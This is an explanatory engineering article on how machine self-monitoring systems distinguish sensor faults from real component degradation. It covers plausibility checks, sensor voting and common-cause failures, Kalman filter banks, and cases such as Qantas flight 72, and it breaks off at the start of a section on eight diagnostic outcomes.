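# Sensor Fault or Real Degradation: How Self-Monitoring Systems Tell Them Apart and What Their Alarms May Trigger

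## Why an abnormal reading has two explanations

Fault detection and isolation is the branch of control engineering that uses a machine's own measurements to determine whether something in it has failed, and what. The part of a system that does this, its monitor, compares sensor readings with their expected values and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Aircraft engines, spacecraft, chemical plants and self-driving cars all have monitors. These are hard to design because a monitor can observe the machine only through sensors, and sensors fail too. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues write in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* that sensors have a reputation as the "weak link" in aerospace, and they mention a space shuttle launch that a sensor failure stopped.

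Jet engines illustrate the problem well because they are hot, expensive and fitted with few sensors. *An Integrated Architecture for On-Board Aircraft Engine Performance Trend Monitoring* (Simon, 2010) reports that an engine's gas path usually has four to eight sensors, most of them installed for engine control. An onboard computer records speeds, pressures and temperatures at a few points in each flight. Software on the ground corrects these readings to standard conditions, then subtracts the values that a model of an average engine gives at the same power setting. The differences are called residuals. The software treats a residual that changes gradually over many flights as ordinary wear, but a sudden jump past a threshold triggers a search for the cause.

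### One equation with two unknowns

Engineers can write any single reading as

y = g(x, h) + b + v

The sensor reports the number y. The operating state x includes speed, altitude and power setting. The health parameters h describe how well the components perform, for example how efficient a compressor is. The function g represents the physics that determines the true temperature or pressure from x and h. The last two terms come from the sensor, where b is its error and v is random noise that averages to zero.

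A monitor has y, a fair idea of x and a model of g. It assumes some reference health, h₀, and computes the residual:

r = y − g(x, h₀) = [g(x, h) − g(x, h₀)] + b + v

Averaging many readings removes v but leaves the sum of h and b. A residual of a given size is equally consistent with a changed h and a perfect sensor, a changed b and a perfect machine, or any combination of changes in h and b.

Adding sensors gives limited help, because each one also adds an unknown error, b. *Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters* (Kobayashi and Simon, 2004) simulates an airliner engine with seven sensors and ten health parameters, an efficiency and a flow capacity for each of five components. The sensors give seven equations for ten unknowns if all of them are accurate, and for seventeen if none can be trusted. Kobayashi and Simon used a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running model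 in step with incoming measurements, and let it adjust six of the health parameters. When they added an error to certain sensors, the filter shifted the health parameters until the model agreed with the false reading. The residuals stayed small, and the sensor fault looked like a change in the engine.

The model g may also be wrong. *A Way to Deal with Model-Plant Mismatch for a Reliable Diagnosis* acknowledges that nobody can tell a model error from a sensor error from the outside. The paper proposes first running the model alongside a healthy engine to learn the model's errors, which are more predictable than a sensor's. The reference health h₀ also becomes outdated. *Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Identification Using Multiple Model-based Hybrid Kalman Filter* (2015) lists normal engine ageing among the major causes of false alarms, and its method relies on re-estimating h₀ after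 a certain number of flights.

### An exhaust temperature 30 degrees too high

Suppose an engine's exhaust temperature reads 30 degrees above expectation. Suppose also, with numbers invented for the purpose, that each 1% loss of turbine efficiency raises the true temperature by 10 degrees at constant power. With d for the percentage lost, and noise left out,

10d + b = 30

A temperature reading 30 degrees above the expected value could come from a turbine that has lost 3% of its performance, or from a healthy turbine whose thermometer reads 30 degrees high. It could also come from a 1% loss with a thermometer that reads 20 degrees high, or a 5% loss with one that reads 20 degrees low. The last case is the most alarming because the sensor error hides part of the loss.

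A second thermometer beside the first measures the same gas, so subtracting one reading from the other cancels g and leaves only the difference between the two sensor errors, plus noise. If the second thermometer shows the expected temperature, at least one of the two is wrong. It is probably the first, because the second would be wrong only if the engine were hot and the thermometer's error happened to offset the rise. If both read 30 degrees high, the engine is probably hot, unless a common-cause failure, such as a shared wiring fault, has pushed both readings the same way. Even perfect agreement between the thermometers doesn't show which component is producing the heat.

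Measuring fuel flow can help separate the two explanations. A worn turbine extracts less work from the gas, so the engine burns more fuel to deliver the same power. If each 1% loss of efficiency adds 0.8% to the fuel flow, this gives a second equation for the efficiency loss d that doesn't include the thermometer error b. If fuel flow is normal, d = 0 and the thermometer error accounts for the whole 30 degrees. If fuel flow is 2.4% above normal, d = 3 and the thermometer is working. If it is 0.8% above normal, the turbine has lost 1% of its efficiency and the thermometer is off by 20 degrees. Engineers call this use of a known physical relation in place of an extra sensor "analytical redundancy". The method is only as accurate as the relation, and the fuel meter has its own error.

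Mechanics reason this way without the algebra. In King Air Magazine's *Spike in Engine Temperature Got Your Attention*, a mechanic describes a twin-engined King Air 200 whose engines both hit their temperature limit before reaching full torque. The shop tested the gauges, found them accurate and refused to release the aircraft. The owner faced two overhauls. The fault was in the "temp stick", a resistor that trims the temperature signal on its way to the cockpit, and both engines had a bad one. With new sticks, the engines made full power within limits and ran for more than 5,000 further hours. The mechanic's rule is to suspect the stick first if temperature jumps on one side while torque, fuel flow and compressor speed do not change. A US Army manual, *TM 55-1510-215-MTF*, follows a similar order. Its checklist for an engine that reaches its temperature limit too early begins with defective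 instruments, thermocouple or wiring, and lists a dirty compressor two lines later.

That order would have misled the pilot in ATSB's *Engine failure, 259 km SSE of Broome, WA* (2009), an Australian accident investigation. On a medical flight in May 2007, the right engine of another King Air began to run hot, and torque, fuel flow and compressor speed also fluctuated slightly. The pilot reduced power, then saw smoke and shut the engine down. A turbine blade had snapped. The accompanying change was larger in Jet-Care's *Turbine rub damage*, a case study by a monitoring company. Temperature rose by almost 60 °C over four flights while the engine's core speed fell by about 3.5%, and an inspection found turbine damage.

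Fuel flow is more useful for confirming that a change is real than for locating its cause. *The Necessity of Implementing Engine Condition Trend Monitoring (ECTM) in Airlines* (2022), a paper Iran presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes a case in which the margin below the temperature limit shrank by more than 50 degrees within two days and the other parameters rose at the same time. The turbine was fine, but a bleed valve, which lets air out of the compressor, had not closed completely.

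The check also fails when the controller uses the faulty sensor. In Kobayashi and Simon's simulation, an error in the core-speed or compressor-inlet-temperature sensor made the controller move a set of adjustable vanes far from their normal position. This actually changed how the engine ran, and the first version of the monitor attributed the change to the hardware.

### How sensors fail and how parts wear

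Balaban and colleagues define a sensor fault as an unexpected deviation in the signal when nothing is wrong with the system under test. Their categories, with the spike added, fit the equation above if b can change over time.

| Form | Sensor error b | Typical trace | Real event with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Constant | One step, then a steady offset | Sudden damage that leaves the part working, but worse |
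| Drift | Grows with time | A slow slope | Fouling, erosion, wear |
| Spike | Large for a moment | A single needle | A brief engine surge |
| Frozen value | Whatever keeps y constant | A flat line | A machine running steadily |
| Added noise | Random, with a wide spread | A thick band | Vibration from a damaged rotor |
| Dropout | Cancels the true value | Zeros or gaps | A shaft that has stopped |

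Sensor faults also include scaling, where the sensor multiplies the true value by a wrong factor, and intermittent faults, which come and go and are the hardest to track. One device can have several of these faults. A thermocouple, for example, measures temperature through the voltage between two joined metals. Corrosion at the joint can cause a bias, a wrong scale or complete failure. Long exposure to heat alters the metals and causes drift. If the bond to the surface loosens, the joint is cooler than the part it measures, so the reading is too low.

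Component degradation takes fewer forms. Gradual degradation comes from dirt, corrosion, erosion, widening clearances and leaking seals. Abrupt degradation comes from events such as a bird or a loose bolt going through the engine. *Discrimination of Rapid and Gradual Deterioration* (2021) warns that both can be present at once and that ignoring either leads to poor maintenance decisions. The direction in which readings move depends on the part. According to *Enhancing Fault Detection and Isolation in an All-Electric Auxiliary Power Unit* (2025), a degraded compressor typically loses efficiency and passes less air, while a degraded turbine loses efficiency and passes more. A sudden shift can also reflect an improvement, such as the one Simon notes after a compressor is washed with water.

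A step in the trace may come from sensor bias or a broken part, and a slope may come from sensor drift or wear. Balaban and colleagues encountered this ambiguity on a test stand with an electromechanical actuator, a motor that drives a large screw. They jammed a ball channel and cut a flaw into the screw, and they added sensor faults to the recorded data in software. The mechanical faults raised the temperature reading, as a biased thermometer would. Vibration helped separate the two, since a jam also shakes the actuator. Even so, when the bias was small, their classifier detected a fault but could not identify it in up to 18% of cases.

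When the shape of a trace does not explain an abnormal reading, its history can help. In another King Air Magazine article, old records showed that a small temperature shift had begun on the first flight recorded after a shop visit. The cause was a change in the wiring harness.

Kobayashi and Simon call a sensor failure "hard" when the error is large and easy to detect, and "soft" when it is small and hard to detect. If a thermometer in a running engine drops to zero, a simple check on range and rate of change will catch it, because no running engine could produce that reading. Soft faults cause most of the trouble. If a reading is off by 30 degrees, for example, a real change in the turbine could have caused the same shift.

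### Three errors and three responses

Detection means finding that something is wrong, and isolation means finding which sensor or component is at fault. Isolation can end with an ambiguity group, a set of faults that cannot be distinguished using the available measurements. A monitor can raise an alarm when there is no fault (a false alarm), raise none when there is one (a missed detection), or detect a real fault but attribute it to the wrong part (a misclassification), for example by attributing turbine damage to a sensor error or the reverse.

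Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculates the threshold for a proposed station with 100,000 measurement channels. Testing each channel once a second means 8.64 billion tests a day, so limiting chance alarms to one every ten days requires a threshold about 6.8 standard deviations from normal. For the hot engine, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, that threshold is 68 degrees from normal. With a steady 30-degree shift, readings would cross it about once every four hours, if the noise is independent from second to second. Turyshev therefore recommends combining evidence over time and across channels, and using at least two physically different measurements of anything critical, such as coolant flow.

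The absence of an alarm can be ambiguous too. Three weeks before the blade broke near Broome, an instrument fault stopped the automatic transfer of engine data to the analysis centre. The centre's software warned of missing data only after 30 days, so nobody noticed. The loss may have made no difference, since the ATSB later checked the pilots' handwritten figures and found no warning signs there either.

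Once an alarm sounds, three responses matter most. Shutdown stops the machine, often automatically when a measurement crosses a fixed limit called a redline. Override replaces the controller's command with another. Deferral leaves the decision to a person, as happened near Broome when the temperature gauge rose. The engine computers that Simon describes take milder steps, storing a code for the mechanics when a fault is minor and switching to a backup when one channel of a duplicated sensor fails. Ignoring a sensor, known as disqualification, also means choosing one of the two explanations, that the sensor is faulty. If the sensor was right, the monitor has discarded the evidence of damage.

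Acting on a false reading can lead to unnecessary overhauls, the shutdown of a good engine in flight, or worse. On Qantas flight 72 in 2008, false data led the flight computers to pitch the airliner's nose down. Dismissing a true reading lets the damage grow or leaves the aircraft in the dangerous condition the alarm signaled, as when a crew mistakes a genuine stall warning for a false one. Raising the alarm threshold to prevent the first mistake makes the second more likely, unless the monitor gets better evidence.

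## Checking sensors against one another

A monitor can often get better evidence with little effort by testing each reading on its own and then comparing it with readings from other sensors that measure the same quantity. Neither step needs a model of the machine. Engineers call the single-reading tests plausibility checks, and three are common.

A range check rejects a value that the sensor or the machine could not produce, such as an exhaust temperature below the outside air temperature while the engine is running. A rate check rejects a change that is too fast to be real. If a thermocouple needs a second or more to warm up, a jump of 300 degrees between samples a tenth of a second apart must come from the wiring or the electronics. A frozen-value check measures how long a reading has stayed exactly the same. Noise normally makes the last digit of a working sensor's reading fluctuate, so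 a reading that stays the same for a minute probably no longer reflects the machine's condition.

The limits on acceptable readings have to be wide, because a real emergency also produces extreme readings. A frozen-value check reveals little when the measured quantity rarely changes. A gas detector in clean air may read close to zero for months whether it works or not. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. In one case, four gas detectors had frozen without any alarm, and staff noticed them by chance.

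A soft fault, such as an exhaust thermometer that reads 30 degrees high, passes all three checks. Exposing it takes another measurement.

### Two sensors, then three

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true exhaust temperature is 600 °C, thermometer A reads 630 and thermometer B reads 602. If the noise in each has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14, and a gap of 28 degrees or more would arise by chance about once in 20 comparisons. Averaging 25 samples from each thermometer reduces the standard deviation of the difference to just under 3 degrees, provided the noise is independent from one sample to the next. A 28-degree gap between the averages would then be about ten standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance.

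Sensors A and B now form an ambiguity group, since either could be at fault. The monitor can act on the higher reading, which protects the engine but leads to false alarms. It can also ignore both readings or alert the pilot that they disagree.

A third thermometer, C, reads 598. A differs from B by 28 degrees and from C by 32, while B and C are 4 degrees apart. With a tolerance of 15 degrees, only B and C agree, so the monitor can disqualify A by majority vote.

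The monitor can also use the median, or middle value, without deciding which sensor is wrong. Here the median is 602, while the average is 610 because it includes a third of A's error. If A failed completely and read 900, the average would rise to 700 but the median would stay at 602. One bad sensor out of three cannot push the median outside the interval between the two good readings. If the bad reading is above both good ones, the median is the higher good reading, and if it is below both, the median is the lower one. If it lies between them, it becomes the median but does little harm.

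Taking the median of three sensors works instantly and needs no threshold, but the faulty sensor stays in the group. If a second sensor later develops a large error in the same direction, the median will be wrong too. Disqualifying the faulty sensor avoids this but leaves only two, and if they disagree, there is no majority to identify the faulty one. Monitors therefore usually disqualify a sensor only after a disagreement has lasted some time.

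### The arithmetic of voting

Many protective systems use each sensor only to determine whether a measurement has crossed a limit. If it has, that sensor votes for an automatic shutdown, or trip. A one-out-of-two system trips the machine on a vote from either of its two sensors, while a two-out-of-three system needs votes from at least two of its three.

Let p be the probability that a sensor fails to vote for a trip when the machine needs one. Let q be the probability that it votes for a trip when nothing is wrong. Assume for now that the sensors fail independently.

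A one-out-of-two system misses a trip only if both sensors miss it, which has probability p × p = p². It trips falsely if either sensor falsely votes to trip. The chance that neither does is (1 − q)², so the chance of a false trip is 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q².

A two-out-of-three system misses a trip if at least two sensors miss it. There are three ways for exactly two sensors to miss it, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to miss it, with probability p³. The total probability is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. Replacing p with q gives the probability of a false trip.

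| Arrangement | Missed trip | With p = 1% | False trip | With q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | p | 1% | q | 1% |
| One out of two | p² | 0.01% | 2q − q² | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 2p − p² | 1.99% | q² | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 3p² − 2p³ | 0.03% | 3q² − 2q³ | 0.03% |

Compared with a single sensor, a pair can reduce either missed trips or false trips, but only by nearly doubling the other. Three sensors reduce both if any two must agree before the system trips. This two-out-of-three arrangement misses three times as many trips as one-out-of-two, in which either sensor can trip the system, but it produces 67 times fewer false trips.

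False trips matter for safety as well as cost. Ye points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020) that operators stop trusting a system that trips too often and may bypass it, and that every investigation and restart gives people another chance to make a mistake.

Ye also gives the formulas as rates, which are more useful for a plant that runs for years. If each sensor produces false votes at a rate λ and a repair takes R hours, a one-out-of-two system trips falsely at a rate of 2λ. A two-out-of-three system trips falsely when one of the three sensors fails (rate 3λ) and one of the other two fails before the repair is finished (probability about 2λR), so its rate is 6λ²R. With 10 false votes per million hours and a repair time of 100 hours, the one-out-of-two system trips falsely every 5.7 years and the two-out-of-three system every 1,900 years.

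The calculation for missed trips needs one correction, because the fault behind them often stays hidden until somebody tests the sensor. So p grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, where λ is now the rate of hidden faults and T is the time between tests. If staff test both sensors on the same day, p peaks for both at the same time, and the average of p² over the interval is λ²T²/3, a third more than the square of the average p.

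### Failures with a shared cause

A figure like 1,900 years should arouse suspicion, because it assumes that sensors of the same make, in the same place, with the same maintenance crew, never fail for the same reason. The usual correction is the beta-factor model. It assigns a share β of each sensor's failures to causes that disable the whole group at once, and treats the rest as independent. The probability of a missed trip for two-out-of-three becomes approximately

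3[(1 − β)p]² + βp

The formula for a one-out-of-two system is the same but without the factor of 3. The first term contains p squared and the second only p, so for reliable sensors the second term is larger even at a small β. With p = 1%, the second term is larger in the two-out-of-three system once β exceeds about 2.8%.

Designers have often assumed values not far above that. Hauge and colleagues looked for common-cause failures in the maintenance records and concluded that the usual values were too low. For process transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, they proposed a β of 15%, compared with 6% in an industry handbook. For gas detectors, they proposed 15% instead of 7%. Both transmitter values appear below, still with p = 1%.

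| β | Missed trips per million demands, one out of two | Share from common causes | Missed trips per million demands, two out of three | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 300 | 0% |
| 6% | 690 | 87% | 870 | 69% |
| 15% | 1,570 | 95% | 1,720 | 87% |

A single sensor would miss 10,000 trips per million demands. Two-out-of-three voting reduces missed trips 34-fold if the sensors fail independently, but only about sixfold if 15% of failures have a common cause (β = 15%). Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. Letting any one of three sensors trip the machine, instead of any one of two, makes it more than 100 times less likely that all of them fail independently, but reduces total missed trips by less than 5%.

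False trips follow the same pattern. Ye adds a common-cause term, βλ, to the false-trip rate for two-out-of-three voting. With β at 15%, the interval between false trips drops from 1,900 years to 74. The common-cause term accounts for 97% of the resulting rate, so Ye accepts βλ alone as an approximation. The β for false trips may differ from the β for missed trips.

The field values of β are uncertain. The transmitter estimate comes from 112 dangerous hidden failures among 1,746 devices, and 32 of those failures belonged to common-cause events. Some installations had no such events for a given type of equipment and others had a great many. The maintenance notes often left the cause unclear. The direction of the finding is more secure than the exact percentage, and the cases themselves are instructive:

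- Three pressure transmitters had their measuring range set the wrong way round.
- Three others, close together, had clogged tubing.
- Nine level transmitters relied on a measuring principle that did not suit their vessels.
- Four flow transmitters were wrong because the real flow was lower than the designers had assumed.

In cases like these, comparing the sensors may reveal nothing. If A and B in the exhaust example share an error of 30 degrees, the readings are 630, 632 and 598, and the vote disqualifies C, the only accurate thermometer.

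In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 stuck in flight. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if the angle is too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when it passes a limit. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° soon after the aircraft left Bilbao with 109 passengers, and sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later. The values were harmless at first, but the limit depends on speed. *Navigation* (2015), a directive from the European regulator EASA, describes how the protection activated as the Mach number rose. The computers then pitched the nose down. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* recounts that about a minute into the descent, they rejected the data from sensor 3, which was not stuck,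 because it differed from the other two.

The aircraft lost 4,000 feet. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015) found that normal use of the sidestick could not stop the protection. It ended only after the crew switched off two of the three air data units.

Identical sensors in similar positions are exposed to the same weather and maintenance. Near Perpignan, two angle-of-attack vanes on another Airbus stopped moving within a short time of each other. Flight Safety Foundation attributes this to water that entered both sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier and then froze at altitude. A vote cannot catch such a pair, but a frozen-value check might, because it tests each sensor separately.

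### Qantas flight 72

On Qantas flight 72, the flight computers accepted bad data from one faulty unit even though two others were working correctly. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a rule that Airbus had added to stop two wrong sensors from outvoting a right one.

The Airbus A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own air data unit, and three primary flight control computers that received data from all three units. For most quantities, the computers used the median. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors sat. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount. In December 1991, on a test flight of the closely related A340, this led the software to reject unit 1, which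 was correct. Airbus rewrote the algorithm, and the new version worked as follows:

1. In normal flight, the computers used the average of values 1 and 2, and limited how fast the result could change.
2. They compared all three values with the median 25 times a second. If one differed by more than a threshold for over a second, they ignored that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. As soon as value 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, they stopped using current values and held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
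4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the current average of values 1 and 2 for one sample, with no limit on its change and no fresh comparison with the median. Then they returned to step 1.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. Step 4 made the computers obtain a new value before they could start another hold.

The algorithm handled most faults well. If value 1 jumped and stayed wrong, the computers rejected unit 1 after one second, before the hold ended, and then averaged values 2 and 3. If value 1 spiked for less than one second, the computers started a hold but did not reject unit 1, and the spike was over by the time the hold ended. But if another spike was present exactly when the hold ended, the computers accepted it as good data in step 4.

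On 7 October 2008 the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40 local time, air data unit 1 began mixing false values with correct ones, and it marked most of the false air data as valid. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds. Shortly afterwards, the recorded angle of attack went from 2.1° to 50.625° and back to 2.1° in three samples taken one second apart. Stall and overspeed warnings, which contradict each other, began to sound in brief bursts. The captain saw his speed and altitude readings fluctuate, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

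The computers filtered out spike after spike for two minutes. Then one spike was present at the end of a hold. The average of unit 1's 50.6° and unit 2's 2.3° was about 26°, far above the stall limit, and two protective functions responded together. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 4° nose-down, and the other added 6°. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick almost at once, but for about two seconds it had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he recovered. In a weaker pitch-down less than three minutes after the first, it lost another 400 feet.

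Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator by feeding in a 26° value for about 0.4 seconds after the hold. The spike had therefore lasted at least that long, but less than the one second after which the computers would have rejected the unit. Airbus needed at least four spikes and two holds to reproduce the second pitch-down.

The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt into the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. About 3% of the people in the front section needed hospital treatment, compared with 21% in the centre and 16% in the rear. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

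Some of the cockpit messages identified the wrong component as faulty. Each flight control computer ran its calculations in two channels and compared the results. The channels sampled the sensor data at slightly different moments, so the spikes made their results differ, and the aircraft reported faults in the computers even though they were working as designed. The crew followed the instructions on the screen and reset computer 3. They also saw a fault message for the inertial half of unit 1, which measures the aircraft's attitude and motion. The message for the air data half, which could have led them to switch off the source of the spikes, appeared 33 minutes after the trouble began.

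The ATSB never found out what triggered the spikes. The unit's processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. Investigators know of only three such episodes in 128 million hours of operation for that type of unit. One of them, in 2006, involved the same unit and caused half an hour of false stall warnings but no pitch-down.

The safety assessment for the rewritten algorithm covered false angle-of-attack data and listed only one way it could force the nose down, which was for two units to fail at once. The calculated probability of that was below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus assumed that the software could cope with any fault in a single unit. One pitch-down in 28 million flight hours was within the rate that certification guidance allowed for an event of this severity, so the aircraft met its numerical target despite the flaw.

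Plausibility checks would probably have helped. With hindsight, ATSB lists range checks on the inputs, limits on how fast each input could change, and a comparison of angle of attack with pitch (the angle of the nose to the horizon). An aircraft cruising level with its nose slightly up cannot have an angle of attack of 50°. ATSB also cautions that every extra check makes the software more complex and can introduce errors, as the 1991 change did.

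### The redesign

As a first step, Airbus told A330 crews eight days after the accident to switch off both halves of an air data unit if the inertial half reported a fault. On 27 December 2008, a different unit on another Qantas A330 failed in the same way. The crew switched off the unit's air data half after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

The new software, which Qantas had installed on its A330s by November 2009, still averages values 1 and 2. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added further comparisons among the three values. The most important addition, described in a separate ATSB (2011) notice, monitors each angle-of-attack signal for oscillation. If a signal oscillates repeatedly, the computers reject its air data unit for the rest of the flight, and the warning system no longer issues false stall warnings based on it. The new rule takes the signal's recent history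 into account, whereas the old rule timed each deviation separately and did not reject a unit for repeated spikes if each lasted less than a second.

After permanently rejecting a unit, the aircraft continues with the other two, even if the fault was intermittent and clears up. Airbus reviewed how the A330 and A340 processed other air data and found some remaining weaknesses, none of them significant, and all on flights where one of the three units was already unavailable. Permanent rejection is acceptable when one unit is erratic and two are sound, as on flight 72, but it also makes a wrong vote permanent. This happened on the A321, where the system rejected the only working sensor.

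### What a vote leaves open

Voting depends on the sensors measuring the same thing. The A340 test flight showed that this condition can fail even when no sensor is broken, because air can meet the two sides of a fuselage at different angles. Damage to a machine can also make working sensors disagree. If a faulty fuel nozzle overheats one part of a turbine's exhaust, the thermometer nearest that part will read differently from the others, and a vote will reject the only sensor that detected the fault.

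Even when voting works, it only shows which reading to believe. If three thermometers all read 630 °C and no common cause has affected them, the exhaust is 30 degrees too hot, but a worn turbine and an open bleed valve would produce the same three readings. Telling these causes apart requires analytical redundancy, which a model of the engine can supply as an additional channel.

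## Using a model of the machine to separate sensor faults from damage

Analytical redundancy works because sensor faults and damage leave different patterns across the measurements. A thermometer error changes one reading, while a worn turbine changes the exhaust temperature, fuel flow and shaft speed together, in proportions that depend on the engine's physics. The fuel-flow check on the hot engine relied on one of these proportions. A monitor with a model of the whole engine can use all of them by comparing the residuals of all the sensors with the pattern each fault would produce.

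The table below adds a third measurement, the engine's core speed, to the hot-engine example. The numbers are again invented, for an engine running at constant power.

| Fault | Exhaust temperature | Fuel flow | Core speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 30 °C high | +30 °C | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel meter reads 2.4% high | 0 | +2.4% | 0 |
| Turbine loses 3% of its efficiency | +30 °C | +2.4% | −0.9% |
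| Dirty compressor passes 3% less air | +18 °C | +1.5% | +1.2% |

A larger or smaller fault multiplies every value in its row by the same factor, so the ratios between the values identify the fault and the factor gives its size. A 1% turbine loss, for example, produces a third of each value in the turbine row.

Without the core-speed column, turbine wear and compressor dirt are almost impossible to tell apart, so they form an ambiguity group. Turbine wear adds 12.5 degrees for each 1% of extra fuel flow and compressor dirt adds 12, a difference that noise would hide. Measuring core speed separates them, because it falls with one fault and rises with the other.

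Combined faults are harder to tell apart. If the turbine has lost 4% and the compressor 3%, their effects on core speed cancel. The temperature is 58 degrees high, fuel flow is 4.7% high, and core speed is normal. A faulty thermometer and a faulty fuel meter could produce the same three residuals. Three measurements cannot separate four faults that may occur in any combination, so the monitor needs an assumption about how many occur at once.

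One way to organise the comparison is to build a separate signal for each fault. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes a bank of "residual generators", each of which produces a signal that stays at zero unless its own fault occurs. Each signal is also meant to equal the size of the fault, because the right response depends on whether a part has failed partly or completely. The paper's example is a chemical reactor in which either the cooling system or the sensor that analyses the product may fail. This approach is harder to apply to engines because they have more possible faults than sensors.

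### How a Kalman filter works

A model of a running engine has to keep up with throttle movements and with metal parts that warm slowly. NASA's engine studies use Kalman filters for this. A Kalman filter repeats three steps many times a second:

1. It uses the latest estimate of the engine's state and the current control commands to predict the next state and every sensor reading.
2. It subtracts the predicted readings from the actual ones.
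3. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual readings.

The size of the move depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the sensor. For a single quantity, the filter multiplies the residual by a gain

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction error and R is the variance of the sensor noise. Suppose the model predicts an exhaust temperature of 600 °C with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a thermometer with a noise of 10 degrees reads 610. Then K = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 602.

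With several sensors, K becomes a matrix, and a residual in one sensor also adjusts the estimates of related quantities. If core speed reads high, for example, the filter may raise its temperature estimates too. This makes good use of accurate sensors, but one faulty sensor can distort every estimate.

### One filter for each sensor

The distortion can help identify the faulty sensor. If a monitor runs several filters, each leaving out a different sensor, a sensor fault distorts all of them except the one that leaves that sensor out. Kobayashi (2003), in *Aircraft Engine Sensor/Actuator/Component Fault Diagnosis Using a Bank of Kalman Filters*, reports that Merrill and colleagues had already used such a bank of filters to help an engine's controls tolerate sensor bias and drift.

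Kobayashi and Simon built on this idea in a 2004 study. Their simulated airliner engine has seven sensors, which measure the speeds of its two shafts and five pressures and temperatures between the compressor and the turbines. Each of the first seven filters ignores one sensor and uses the other six. From those six readings and the control commands, it estimates the engine's state, which consists of the two shaft speeds and the temperatures of seven metal parts.

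To measure how well filter i fits its data, the monitor computes a weighted sum of squared residuals:

WSSRᵢ = Σ [(yⱼ − ŷⱼ) / σⱼ]²

The sum covers the six sensors that filter i uses. For each sensor j, yⱼ is the reading, ŷⱼ is the filter's estimate and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise. Dividing by σⱼ puts speeds, pressures and temperatures on the same scale. Because the scaled residuals are squared, a single residual of five standard deviations adds 25 to the sum, while six residuals of one standard deviation each add a total of 6.

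If the exhaust thermometer develops a bias, the WSSR rises for the six filters that use its readings and stays low for the seventh, which does not use them. When six values cross their thresholds and one does not, the monitor attributes the fault to the sensor excluded from that one filter.

This scheme can misidentify damage as a sensor fault. All seven filters model a healthy engine, so a damaged compressor raises the WSSR of each, but by different amounts. If six cross their thresholds and the seventh falls just short, the monitor reports a fault in a working sensor. It cannot prevent this error by leaving the compressor out of the calculation, as it can with a sensor.

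### A filter that assumes damage

Kobayashi and Simon therefore added an eighth filter, which uses all seven sensors, assumes they are accurate and lets the engine's health vary. Ideally it would estimate all ten health parameters, but seven sensors can determine at most seven.

The eighth filter adjusts only six of the ten parameters: the flow capacities of all five components and the efficiency of the high-pressure compressor. Kobayashi and Simon chose these six by trial and error, and with them the filter could reproduce the sensor readings accurately even when all ten parameters had changed. In that case, the six values no longer describe the real condition of the parts because they also include the effects of the other four, so Kobayashi and Simon call them tuning parameters.

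The eighth filter's WSSR should stay low when the engine is damaged and rise when a sensor is faulty. It reliably stayed low for engine damage but did not reliably rise for sensor faults, because with some sensors the filter could match the false reading by shifting the tuning parameters.

The invented engine shows how such a match can be exposed. Suppose the monitor has only temperature and fuel flow, the thermometer reads 30 degrees high, and a filter may adjust the turbine loss t and the compressor loss c, both in percent. To reproduce the readings it needs

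10t + 6c = 30 for temperature

0.8t + 0.5c = 0 for fuel flow

The solution is t = 75 and c = −120, so the residuals vanish only if the turbine has lost three quarters of its efficiency and the compressor passes 120% more air than a clean one. Damage normally changes several readings together, so the filter can reproduce a change in a single reading only by combining huge changes in the two components whose effects on the other readings cancel.

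Kobayashi and Simon found by experiment that the tuning parameters reveal these false matches. They compute a weighted sum of squared tuners,

WSST = dᵀWd

where d is the list of tuning parameters, measured as deviations from the engine's reference health, and W contains weights that the designer chooses. If every weight is 1, this is the sum of the squares. In the example, the false match gives 75² + 120² = 20,025, while a real 3% turbine loss gives 9. In the engine simulation, real damage generally raised WSST only a little. Whenever the filter kept WSSR low despite a faulty sensor, WSST became very large. The monitor therefore accepts damage as the explanation only if both signals are below their thresholds.

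### Eight possible results

Each filter represents one possible explanation of the readings. When its signal crosses the threshold, the monitor rejects that explanation. The combinations give eight cases:

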